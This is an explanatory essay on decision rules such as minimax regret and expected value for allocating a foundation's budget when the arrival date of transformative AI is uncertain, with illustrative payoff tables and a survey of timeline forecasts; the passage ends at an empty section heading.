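# Minimax regret and robust decision rules for dividing resources when the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain

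## The decision and the kinds of uncertainty in it

Suppose a foundation has 100 million dollars to divide among three kinds of work. Option A is urgent AI safety work, meaning research and policy that must be in place before AI systems become powerful enough to remake society. Option B is a thirty-year programme in another cause, such as building a research field from nothing, which achieves little in its first decade and a great deal in its last. Option C is work outside AI that produces results within a few years, such as a vaccination campaign. The best division depends on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives around 2030, the upheaval disrupts B long before it matures. If it arrives around 2070, B has time to mature, and much of the hurried work under A becomes outdated before anyone needs it. Nobody knows which will happen, and the experts who have put probabilities on it disagree.

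Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several procedures for such a case. The most familiar one weights each outcome by its probability. Minimax regret needs no probabilities, and other procedures can work with several conflicting sets of them. People often call these alternatives robust because a funder uses them to look for an allocation that does tolerably well whenever AI arrives, even if another would do better under a particular forecast.

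### Transformative AI and its arrival date

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and its arrival date is the year in which it arrives. The term and this threshold come from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained the priorities of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky also gave more concrete tests. A system would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists who develop a technology that drives such a transition. It would also probably qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Neither test requires a machine to match people at everything, so a system with a few superhuman skills and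 many gaps could count.

The threshold for transformative AI is vague. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. This vagueness is a practical problem for a funder when two forecasts give different years and turn out to predict different events.

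A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the dates when transformative AI might arrive. *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives the forecast of Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. Ord means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued aims its makers did not intend) and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because it matters for planning, since changes of that size would probably disrupt any project that had not yet produced results. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival before about 2029 and a 10% chance of dates after about 2126. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5. Ord gave the same median and interval in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines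 go wrong*, where he described transformative AI as a deadline for having an impact.

The foundation's problem has only two arrival dates, "early" (around 2030) and "late" (around 2070), so it is far coarser than Ord's curve. His median falls between them, and someone has to decide how much of the curve counts as early. Under his forecast, the probability of early arrival is about 0.2 if early means within five years and 0.5 if it means any time up to 2038. That difference alone can reverse a recommendation based on probabilities.

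Reducing a forecast to a single year loses even more information. Ord illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would probably be preparing for the wrong one, by Kokotajlo's own estimate.

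### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Under risk, the chooser knows the probabilities. A roulette player, for example, does not know where the ball will land but knows the chance of every slot. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished such cases from those where the probabilities cannot be calculated, which later writers have divided into further kinds.

Ambiguity arises when the evidence does not single out one probability from several candidates. The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives the example of a person whose confidence in a claim is best represented by a range, say from 0.1 to 0.4, rather than by any point inside it. Karnofsky reported his view of AI similarly. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more and called that figure moderately robust, but he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. A foundation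 also faces ambiguity when the forecasters it reads disagree. Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI is 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The different thresholds explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

One response to ambiguity is to average the competing forecasts. Ord remarks that one could do much worse than simply mix together three forecasts made in 2023 by Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra. The mixture is a single distribution, so the foundation again faces a problem of risk. But the mixing weights are a judgement about who is likely to be right, and a funder with no basis for choosing among the forecasters may have no better basis for weighting them. Much of the dispute between expected value and rival decision rules is about whether assigning such weights is legitimate.

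RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) adds uncertainty about which actions will be available. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's *Deep Uncertainty* traces the term to 2003 work by Lempert and others and mentions "severe uncertainty" as an alternative term.

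All of this applies to the foundation. Researchers disagree about the model: whether small refinements of present methods will lead to transformative AI, or whether it needs new ideas. They also disagree about the probabilities. Two trustees who agreed on every fact could still differ over how to weigh a lower risk of AI catastrophe against lives saved by a vaccination campaign, and even a perfect timeline forecast would not settle that disagreement.

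A wide distribution does not by itself make uncertainty deep. Ord's interval spans almost a century, yet a funder who trusted his curve completely would face only risk, as the roulette player does. Ord describes the situation as deep uncertainty but then reasons with his curve as if it were risk. He argues that a book takes about five years to have an effect, so a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then leaves the book with 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. The calculation is sound if the 1 in 5 estimate is, and how far anyone should trust such estimates is an empirical question about forecasting.

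Even a funder who distrusts all the numbers should not assume a convenient date. In Wiblin's interview, Ord compares the funder to a town below a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It also needs to start on earthworks to divert the lava, which would be useless against an eruption within a year but might save the town from one in ten years. The comparison shows why the town should prepare for both dates, but it needs a decision rule to determine how much to spend on each.

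### What a decision rule takes in and gives out

A decision rule is a procedure that turns a description of a choice into a recommendation. The description includes at least the options, the states and the payoffs. An option is something the chooser can do, which here means a way of dividing the 100 million dollars. A, B and C are the options that give everything to one kind of work. A state is a way the world could turn out that affects the result and that the chooser does not control. Here the states are early and late arrival. A payoff is what an option achieves in a state, measured on a common scale of value. To use invented figures for the foundation, spending everything on A has a payoff of 100 if arrival is early and 20 if it is late. Some rules also need the probabilities of the states.

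Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, writes the payoff of option $c$ in state $s$ as $w(c, s)$. If the chooser knew the true state $s^*$, the problem would be trivial: pick the option with the largest $w(c, s^*)$. Without that knowledge, almost everyone accepts one principle, dominance. An option $d$ weakly dominates $c$ if

$$w(d, s) \ge w(c, s) \text{ for every state } s, \text{ and } w(d, s) > w(c, s) \text{ for at least one.}$$

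There is no reason to choose $c$ when $d$ is available. But dominance does little to narrow the foundation's choice. A does best if arrival is early and B if it is late, while C beats B in the early case and A in the late one, so none of the three dominates another. Whether a mixture of two of them dominates the third depends on the figures and on how payoffs grow with spending. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) identifies the choice among undominated options as the fundamental difficulty of the subject, and Manski holds that there is no clearly best way to make it.

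Before applying any rule, someone has to draw up a table of options, states and payoffs, and the choices made in doing so can matter as much as the rule. Helgeson notes a standard requirement that the states should not depend on the options. The foundation's table meets this requirement only if its grants don't affect the arrival date. If A included a campaign for a moratorium on superintelligence, which Ord favours, the grants might delay arrival, and "early" and "late" would not be proper states because they would depend on the option chosen. Listing the states also involves judging what is possible. A table that stops at 2070 omits arrival after 2126, to which Ord gives a 10% probability.

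### How the rules came about

The mathematician Abraham Wald laid the foundations in papers of 1939 and 1945 and a book of 1950. He wanted a rule for statisticians who could not assign a probability to each state, and he proposed judging every procedure by its worst result. Applied to payoffs, this is the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) describes this as a game between the statistician and an opponent called Nature, who tries to do as much damage as possible.

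In 1951 Leonard Savage called the maximin criterion "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. Manski confirms this for medical trials, where a maximin chooser disregards the trial data whatever they are. The alternative associated with Savage measures each option by its regret, the gap between its result in a given state and the best result any option could have achieved in that state. A disaster that no option could have prevented therefore doesn't count against any of them.

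The everyday sense of "regret" is easily confused with the technical one. The list of mistakes in Wiblin's interview with Ord includes choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact, and the example is people who dread having spent years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete. That dread is a feeling about one possible state, whereas technical regret is calculated for every state, by subtracting the plan's result from the best result achievable in that state. It therefore counts a funder's loss from rushing when there was time just as strictly as the loss from a project made obsolete. Ord judges plans by expected impact, so he might well reject the technical rule too, but his remark about dread does not by itself refute it.

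Savage later abandoned this family of rules. He came to hold that a rational chooser always has personal probabilities, and in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of the school that treats probability as long-run frequency.

Others doubted that people always have such precise probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, John Maynard Keynes had already argued in 1921 that people cannot always put a number on an argument's probability. Isaac Levi gave the name "credal set" to a set of probability distributions that together represent one person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied axioms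 for a cautious rule that judges an option by its lowest expected value over such a set. Peter Walley published a treatise on imprecise probabilities in 1991.

Engineers and policy analysts at organisations such as RAND and the Dutch institute Deltares developed the planning methods largely independently of this literature. They worked on reservoirs, flood defences and adaptation to climate change, where detailed regional forecasts are expensive and often overconfident. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice based on prediction can, in such conditions, undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Many of these analysts therefore start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail.

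Helgeson retells an example from Casey Brown and co-workers about Boston's water supply. They required a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any year, modelled how that chance varies with rainfall and temperature, and identified the climates in which the existing reservoirs would fall short. This gave two states, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", and nobody needed to ask climate scientists for probabilities until those states were defined. But "Too Dry" covers shortfalls from slight to severe, so no single payoff describes it. The foundation's "early" and "late" have the same problem.

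Five procedures from this history bear on the foundation's choice. Expected value multiplies each of an option's payoffs by the probability of its arrival date, adds the results and selects the option with the largest sum. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret, over all arrival dates, is smallest. With a credal set, the funder calculates each option's expected value under every distribution that the evidence leaves open, then applies a further rule to the resulting ranges. Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and a minimum requirement, and measures how wrong the estimate can be before each option misses the requirement. RAND's Robust Decision Making runs candidate strategies through many simulated futures to find the conditions under which each one fails, so that planners can repair or replace it. Expected value and minimax regret produce a choice, apart from ties,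 but planning methods such as info-gap analysis and Robust Decision Making often do not. Helgeson observes that applied frameworks of this kind frequently lack any discernible decision rule, so a foundation that uses one may understand better how its allocations could fail but still have to choose between them.

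## How the arrival date changes what each cause achieves

The figures in the foundation's payoff table are illustrative and describe no actual grants.

| Whole budget spent on | Early arrival (around 2030) | Late arrival (around 2070) |
|---|---|---|
| A: urgent AI safety work | 100 | 20 |
| B: long-horizon programme in another cause | 10 | 90 |
| C: quick-payoff work outside AI | 45 | 50 |

Each figure is the good that 100 million dollars does compared with leaving the money unspent. If arrival is early rather than late, B achieves a ninth as much, C achieves a tenth less, and A achieves five times as much.

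People already reason with tables like this, though often with words instead of numbers in the cells. In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, Häberli (2025) asked whether current projects in global health and animal welfare would hold up if AI reshaped the world within 10 to 15 years. Patrick Hoang, a student who replied, drew up a table of his own choices. Rushing into AI work would have a huge impact if AI arrived in the 2030s and he was well positioned, but it would leave him with a stalled career if AI arrived in the 2060s or later. Staying on his current path looked better for a late arrival and worse for an early one. A foundation faces a similar condition, because A can reach 100 only if capable people are available to use the money.

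### The years between 2030 and 2070

Two columns leave out every date in between, including Ord's median of 2038. The simplest remedy is to draw a straight line between the two figures for each option. If $t$ is the number of years from 2030 to arrival, with $t$ between 0 and 40, then

$$A = 100 - 2t, \qquad B = 10 + 2t, \qquad C = 45 + \frac{t}{8}.$$

| Arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 10 | 45 |
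| 2040 | 80 | 30 | 46.25 |
| 2050 | 60 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 2060 | 40 | 70 | 48.75 |
| 2070 | 20 | 90 | 50 |

B overtakes A when $100 - 2t = 10 + 2t$, which gives $t = 22.5$, or the middle of 2052, when both are worth 55. C is never the best option. It beats B until late 2048 and beats A only from late 2055, so for about seven years it is the worst of the three. Its appeal is that it does a moderate amount of good whenever AI arrives. If AI arrives at Ord's median, A, B and C are worth 84, 26 and 46. These payoffs are much closer to the early column than to the late one.

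The formulas stop at 2070 because A would otherwise fall to zero in 2080 and then turn negative, which would mean that safety research does harm just by being early.

If half the money always did half the good, an even split between A and B would achieve 55 in every year, which is more than C ever does. With diminishing returns the split would do even better, because the first 50 million dollars in each area would buy more than half the benefit. But a new research field may need a minimum number of posts, students and journals before it achieves anything, in which case half the money could achieve far less than half as much. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains how that research organisation divides donations among charitable funds, assumes diminishing returns. It allocates money two million dollars at a time and lowers a fund's estimated cost-effectiveness as the fund receives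 more.

### Four ways early arrival devalues a project

To replace invented figures with estimates, a funder can start from the benefits $b_c(s)$ that project $c$ would produce in each year $s$ if transformative AI never came. For arrival in year $T$, the funder counts the benefits before $T$ in full and multiplies the later ones by a factor $k$:

$$w(c, T) = \sum_{s < T} b_c(s) + k \sum_{s \ge T} b_c(s).$$

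If $k$ is 0, arrival eliminates all the benefits the project had yet to deliver. If $k$ is 1, arrival doesn't change the value of those benefits, and if $k$ is above 1, arrival makes them more valuable. The value of $k$ depends on the project and may depend on $T$.

Suppose B starts in 2027 and produces 1 unit of good a year for ten years, then 4 a year for twenty. Its full value is 90, as in the late column. By 2030 it has produced 3 units, so an early payoff of 10 implies that 7 of the remaining 87 survive, and $k$ is about 0.08. With the same $k$, B would be worth about 64 if arrival came in 2050, whereas the straight line gives 50. We should expect errors of that size when a line joins only two points.

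**AI arrives before the project matures.** This affects the split between the two sums. Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* separates "fast" interventions, such as pain relief, from "slow" ones, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, whose benefits accumulate over many years. In Cook's model, spending on slow interventions builds up a stock of benefits that gradually shrinks and counts only until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which amounts to setting $k$ at 0. In one run, the best fast interventions had five times the first-year impact of the slow ones but a quarter of the long-run impact. When Cook moved the median arrival date from 2040 to 2030, the best plan included more spending on fast interventions. Cook built the model as an illustration and warns that it is sensitive to its inputs.

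**Aligned AI solves the problem anyway.** If AI that shares its makers' aims eradicates malaria in 2032, a malaria programme due to finish in 2050 loses most of its value. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, who dispute the claim that short timelines make other causes useless, reply that problems often persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Someone has to turn an invention into a reliable product and then deliver it, and laws, customs or vested interests can block either step. Effective HIV treatments already exist, but recent political changes in the United States removed money and infrastructure for delivering them.

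They also point out that opponents will have AI. Meat companies can use it to make factory farming cheaper and to defend it politically, whereas no industry lobbies to preserve malaria. Their case is weaker where it relies on the years needed to build factories for cultured meat, since a much richer world could build many plants at once. The doubt about whether people would eat cultured meat is harder to answer.

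**Misaligned AI could end the gains.** An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would end the benefits of every earlier project. So would a nuclear war that killed everyone, yet few people conclude that all other charity should stop. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 for AI, estimates he has since revised slightly. But even a 10% chance of losing all later benefits reduces their expected value by only 10%. This risk alone would bring $k$ close to 0 only if a funder were very confident of disaster. Some disasters would instead leave people and animals alive under a permanent tyranny or vastly expanded factory farming, and work that made those outcomes less likely would become more important.

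**Disruption makes the project's plan unworkable.** Even if AI neither solves the problem nor kills anyone, it may eliminate the institutions a project depends on. One response is to save the money until the new world is easier to understand. The Rethink Priorities researchers object that a cause that stops work loses its experts, leaving nobody to act once conditions stabilize. They add that some knowledge will last, such as what makes chickens suffer. They also argue that if a funder has no idea whether AI will help or hinder a plan, the possibilities may cancel out, leaving the plan's expected value roughly unchanged.

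*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* takes nearly the opposite view, that worlds after transformative AI would be so strange that a funder should discount the long-run value of most interventions to about zero, unless there is a specific reason to think an intervention robust. The disagreement is about whether the unknown effects cancel out. For many long programmes they probably do not, because a thirty-year plan needs its funding, legal basis and political allies to last, and a large upheaval could break such a plan in many more ways than it could improve it. The argument that the effects cancel out is more plausible for things that depend on few institutions, such as knowledge about animal pain.

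### Reduced value is not zero value

The four mechanisms contribute to a more sweeping argument that only direct work on AI is worth funding, because all the value of the future depends on how the arrival of transformative AI goes and only such work can make it go well. The Rethink Priorities researchers dispute both premises. The transition may be a series of changes spread over decades and countries, leaving plenty of time for other projects to matter. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government with a monopoly of major weapons. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy remained important throughout the nuclear age.

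Other causes can also help the AI transition directly. Systems that detect new pathogens would be useful if someone used AI to build one, and research on animal minds could influence the values that developers give to AI systems. The argument from unpredictability also applies to AI safety, because the effects of a grant for AI policy after 2030 may be as hard to foresee as those of a grant for animal welfare.

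These objections succeed against an entry of zero in the early column but are much weaker against an entry of 10. A project that keeps 30% of its value may still be a poor choice, and one that keeps all of it may still do less good than AI safety work. The researchers set aside the comparison with AI safety work, so they show that a funder must estimate the entries, but not that the entries will favour other causes.

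Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund with a single deduction for AI. If a worldview assigned a probability of X% to a near-term AI catastrophe, every fund outside AI safety lost X% of its score under that worldview. The current method gives each fund its own multiplier and models extinction risk separately. A multiplier below 1 means that AI developments will reduce the fund's cost-effectiveness, and one above 1 means that they will increase it. This method is better suited to causes that AI could make more urgent, but each multiplier is still an average over all arrival dates. An average of 0.5 could describe a project that always loses half its value or one that loses everything in half the cases, so the foundation needs two multipliers for each option, one for early arrival and one for late.

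### Testing the table on real projects

Deworming shows how much can depend on the arrival date. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, values the treatment largely because children who receive it may earn more as adults, so much of the benefit comes decades later. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* criticised GiveWell's annual discount rate of 4%, of which 1.4 percentage points covered the chance of major changes in the world. It took a forecast from August 2022 by Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040, and converted it into a constant annual probability $x$:

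$$(1 - x)^{18} = 0.5, \quad \text{so } x \approx 3.8\%.$$

The forecast with a median of 2040 suggested a discount rate of 7%, including an allowance for other upheavals, which cut the cost-effectiveness of the deworming charities by 45-46%. A survey of 738 experts with a median of 2059 suggested a rate of 5% and a cut of 19%. Assuming a constant probability is crude, as the post concedes, and both forecasts are now four years old. Still, moving the median by 19 years can change a project's estimated value by a quarter or more of the original figure.

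Replies to the post suggested that extra income may matter less if AI makes everyone richer, while a life saved may matter more if AI makes lives longer and better. The effects might also reach the poorest countries years after the richest. No discount rate can handle this, because the same arrival date can lower the value of one benefit and raise the value of another, even within one charity.

An insecticide-treated bednet lasts about three years, so one that a family receives in 2027 gives nearly all its protection by 2030. Most of its benefit, though, is the decades of life gained by a child who would otherwise have died of malaria, and if AI arrives in 2030, those decades come after arrival. The child gains three years at most if AI kills everyone that year, but may gain more than anyone now assumes if the transition goes well. A 10% chance of losing those later years would produce roughly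 C's drop from 50 to 45, with nothing added for a transition that goes well.

How the arrival date affects the value of funding a vaccine platform, a reusable method for making vaccines against new pathogens, depends on what the money buys. AI is likely to be strongest at invention, so laboratory research that takes ten years may be obsolete before it finishes. Clinical trial networks and factories are harder to replace. They could gain value, because AI could make pathogens easier to design, which would increase the need for fast vaccine production. A funder might therefore give the research a $k$ close to 0 and the factories a $k$ above 1.

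Climate infrastructure can pay off over decades and still be valuable if transformative AI arrives early. A flood barrier that takes eight years to build and lasts for eighty delivers most of its benefit after 2030, but that benefit does not depend on a political campaign or a research community surviving until then. AI's arrival will not lower the sea, so the barrier keeps much of its value unless AI brings catastrophe or a far cheaper way to protect or move the people behind it. A programme to lower the cost of clean energy is more likely to lose value, since AI might achieve the same reductions sooner. Rethink Priorities is still assessing whether climate funds meet its requirements for quality and data, so it has no multipliers for either kind of project.

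A new research field comes closest to B. After three years, it may have produced a few doctoral students and a conference, and AI may then do the research faster than they can. But the entry still depends on what the field studies. Research on which animals feel pain, for example, could affect laws or the data developers use to train AI before arrival, and those effects might last. By the standard of the animal welfare review, the funder would need a specific account of how the research would have such effects before crediting the field with more than a token early payoff.

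### What AI safety work achieves at each date

The formula with $k$ suits B and C, whose benefits arrive year by year. Most of A's benefit comes from making the arrival itself go better, so its payoff needs a different calculation. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the common assumption that safety work achieves most when time is short. The usual reasons for that assumption are that fewer others are doing the work and the danger of AI taking control is greater. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a given effort if a particular timeline turns out to be true. The probability of that timeline is separate, and enters the expected-value calculation as a weight.

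Forethought compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This may happen before transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it, and even the last date is 25 years before 2070. Let $p$ be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and $v$ the value of the future without one. A grant that raises $p$ is worth $\Delta p \times v$, and one that raises $v$, for instance by preventing a coup that uses AI, is worth $p \times \Delta v$. The same reduction in takeover risk is therefore worth more when $v$ is higher.

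To estimate $v$, Forethought assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one. Two researchers, whom the note calls Mia and Will, each guessed the probability of clearing four hurdles in turn, given that no takeover happens. Their estimates, with Mia's first in each cell, were:

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
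| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure in reflecting on or combining values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |

Multiplying each researcher's four figures gives $v$. Mia's $v$ is about 0.21 in the 2027 world and 0.27 in the 2035 world, and Will's is 0.044 and 0.068. Forethought concludes from these that the future is worth about 30-50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, mainly because a sudden leap in AI makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Forethought also puts the medium figure 55-90% above the long one, chiefly because China is more likely to lead by 2045 and both researchers expect Chinese dominance to carry a greater risk of concentrated power. The top of that range is too high because Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about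 0.157, not the 0.14 printed in the note. With the correct product, her medium future is worth about 75% more than her long one.

These numbers are guesses. Forethought labels the work a rough research note, and the researchers call several of their inputs "illegible guesses". They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first. Mia's and Will's estimates of $v$ differ by a factor of four or five for 2027 and 2035, although their ratios between dates are closer. Even if these estimates are wrong, the value of preventing a takeover depends on what comes afterwards.

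On Forethought's figures, work against takeover achieves more in the 2027 world only if it can reduce the risk there by 30-50% more than in the 2035 world. For example, a funder able to cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may be able to do this. It doubts that funders can, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry and a slower transition might let them pay for large amounts of AI labour under human control. Resources also grow with time. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10-25% a year, which would make it two to six times as large after eight years. For work that improves the future without affecting takeover risk, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more.

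If Forethought is right about funders, A should rise until about 2035 before it declines, whereas the line $A = 100 - 2t$ is highest in 2030 and falls every year. The argument is weaker for a foundation with 100 million dollars than for the tens of billions Forethought has in mind, since a few hundred existing researchers could absorb the smaller sum. But the foundation still could not assume that an earlier date makes its safety grants more valuable.

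### Putting both columns in the same unit

A funder who knows the arrival date needs only to rank the options and judge the gaps between them. A funder who doesn't must also compare gaps across dates, which requires measuring them in the same unit. Suppose A beats B by 90 if arrival is early, and B beats A by 70 if it is late. Wrongly choosing B looks like the worse mistake. If a trustee then discovers that the early figures used a unit worth half as much as the late ones, the early gap shrinks to 45 and wrongly choosing A becomes the worse mistake, even though no forecast has changed and the options still compare the same way within each date.

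Finding a common unit is difficult even without a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities converts its results to a scale that gives one human year lived with disability a weight of 1 and assigns other weights to years of life saved, doublings of one person's income and years of animal suffering averted. Those weights would have to vary with the arrival date if AI made income plentiful in 2030 in one scenario and not until 2070 in another. On Forethought's estimates, the value of a one-point cut in takeover risk also varies with the date, so the funder must convert it to the common unit before entering it in the table.

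The baseline also affects which option maximin selects. The foundation's figures measure the difference its money makes. If they measured the total value of the world instead, a risk of extinction under early arrival would lower all three early entries by the same large amount, say 1,000. Each grant would be as useful as before, but maximin would switch from C, which has the highest worst payoff in the original table (45), to A, because every option's worst payoff would now be in the early column, where A has the highest payoff.

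Extinction raises a larger problem of scale. If A reduces the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 when arrival is early, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Counting a trillion future people as well raises that to about ten million, roughly 125 times as many. A's early payoff would then go from 100 to over 12,000 on the same scale, a larger change than any plausible revision of the arrival date would cause. A vaccination campaign's payoff would change far less.

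Rethink Priorities limits this effect in several ways. Some of its worldviews exclude effects beyond about a hundred years. One of its cautious profiles gives less weight to simulated results above the 97.5th percentile, and the final allocation is a compromise among worldviews. The organisation acknowledges that the cut-off is a judgement call, and that small changes in how it divides extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear causes can shift a significant part of the allocation. The foundation's figures already reflect some such limit, with the best early payoff only ten times the worst. Trustees who reject the limit would need a different table, and could see this by filling in the early column twice, once for people alive today and once for everyone who might ever live.

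## How far timeline probabilities can be trusted

A funder who has filled in both columns of the payoff table may want to assign each a probability. The central dates of forecasts available in November 2026 range from 2027 to 2098. Differences in definition explain only part of that spread, and the record of past AI forecasts is of limited help in resolving the rest.

### What current forecasts predict

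The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a system so capable that an AI company would rather work with it alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35-65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would probably be transformative by Karnofsky's standard, since it could do the work of scientists unaided. The median of 2030 that Ord quoted for Kokotajlo, one of the update's authors, is now out of date.

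Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gives later dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Metaculus users put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. These figures are only a rough guide, because Metaculus has more than one definition of AGI and the article does not specify which one applies. The article also misreports the median of a well-known survey by seven years.

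The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

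The 2050 date is conditional, which is easy to forget when quoting it. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives a probability of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". When the question was instead about the date every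 occupation would be automatable, the median was 2098. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, early 2026, from TechBullion | AGI, definition not specified | 2033 |
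| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, from Portfolio | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April-May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, from Portfolio | Every occupation is automatable | 2098 |

People disagree even when they answer the same question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI progress would soon accelerate, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. A funder who relied on the specialists would therefore use a probability 2.5 times as high as a funder who relied on the superforecasters.

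### How the question changes the answer

The two dates from AI Impacts are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every job too, and the second event should not come 56 years after the first. The gap was even wider in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), where the medians from 2,778 respondents were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Few individuals may have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts gives each person a random subset of the questions, but the group's two answers cannot both be reliable forecasts.

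A RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, offers the mistaken explanation that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. Language models did most of the review's drafting, with people directing and checking the work, so its details need care. It also reports that different framings of a question about the same milestone can move the estimate by 10-15 years. For example, forecasters can be asked for the year by which the event has a 50% chance or for the chance by a given year, although both framings should produce the same curve.

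The published curve also depends on the analyst's choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then fits a continuous curve to each respondent's three points and combines the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. A statement such as "researchers give a 40% chance by 2038" therefore depends partly on the method of analysis.

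The Forecasting Research Institute made a different kind of mistake with early results from its panel. It had asked people to predict what the panel would later judge, then reported their answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. It corrected the report after a reader objected (see the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*). The 80% for the AGI question is likewise the chance that most panel members will agree that AGI exists, and they could still be arguing about the definition after the world had changed radically.

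### Forecasts that events have tested

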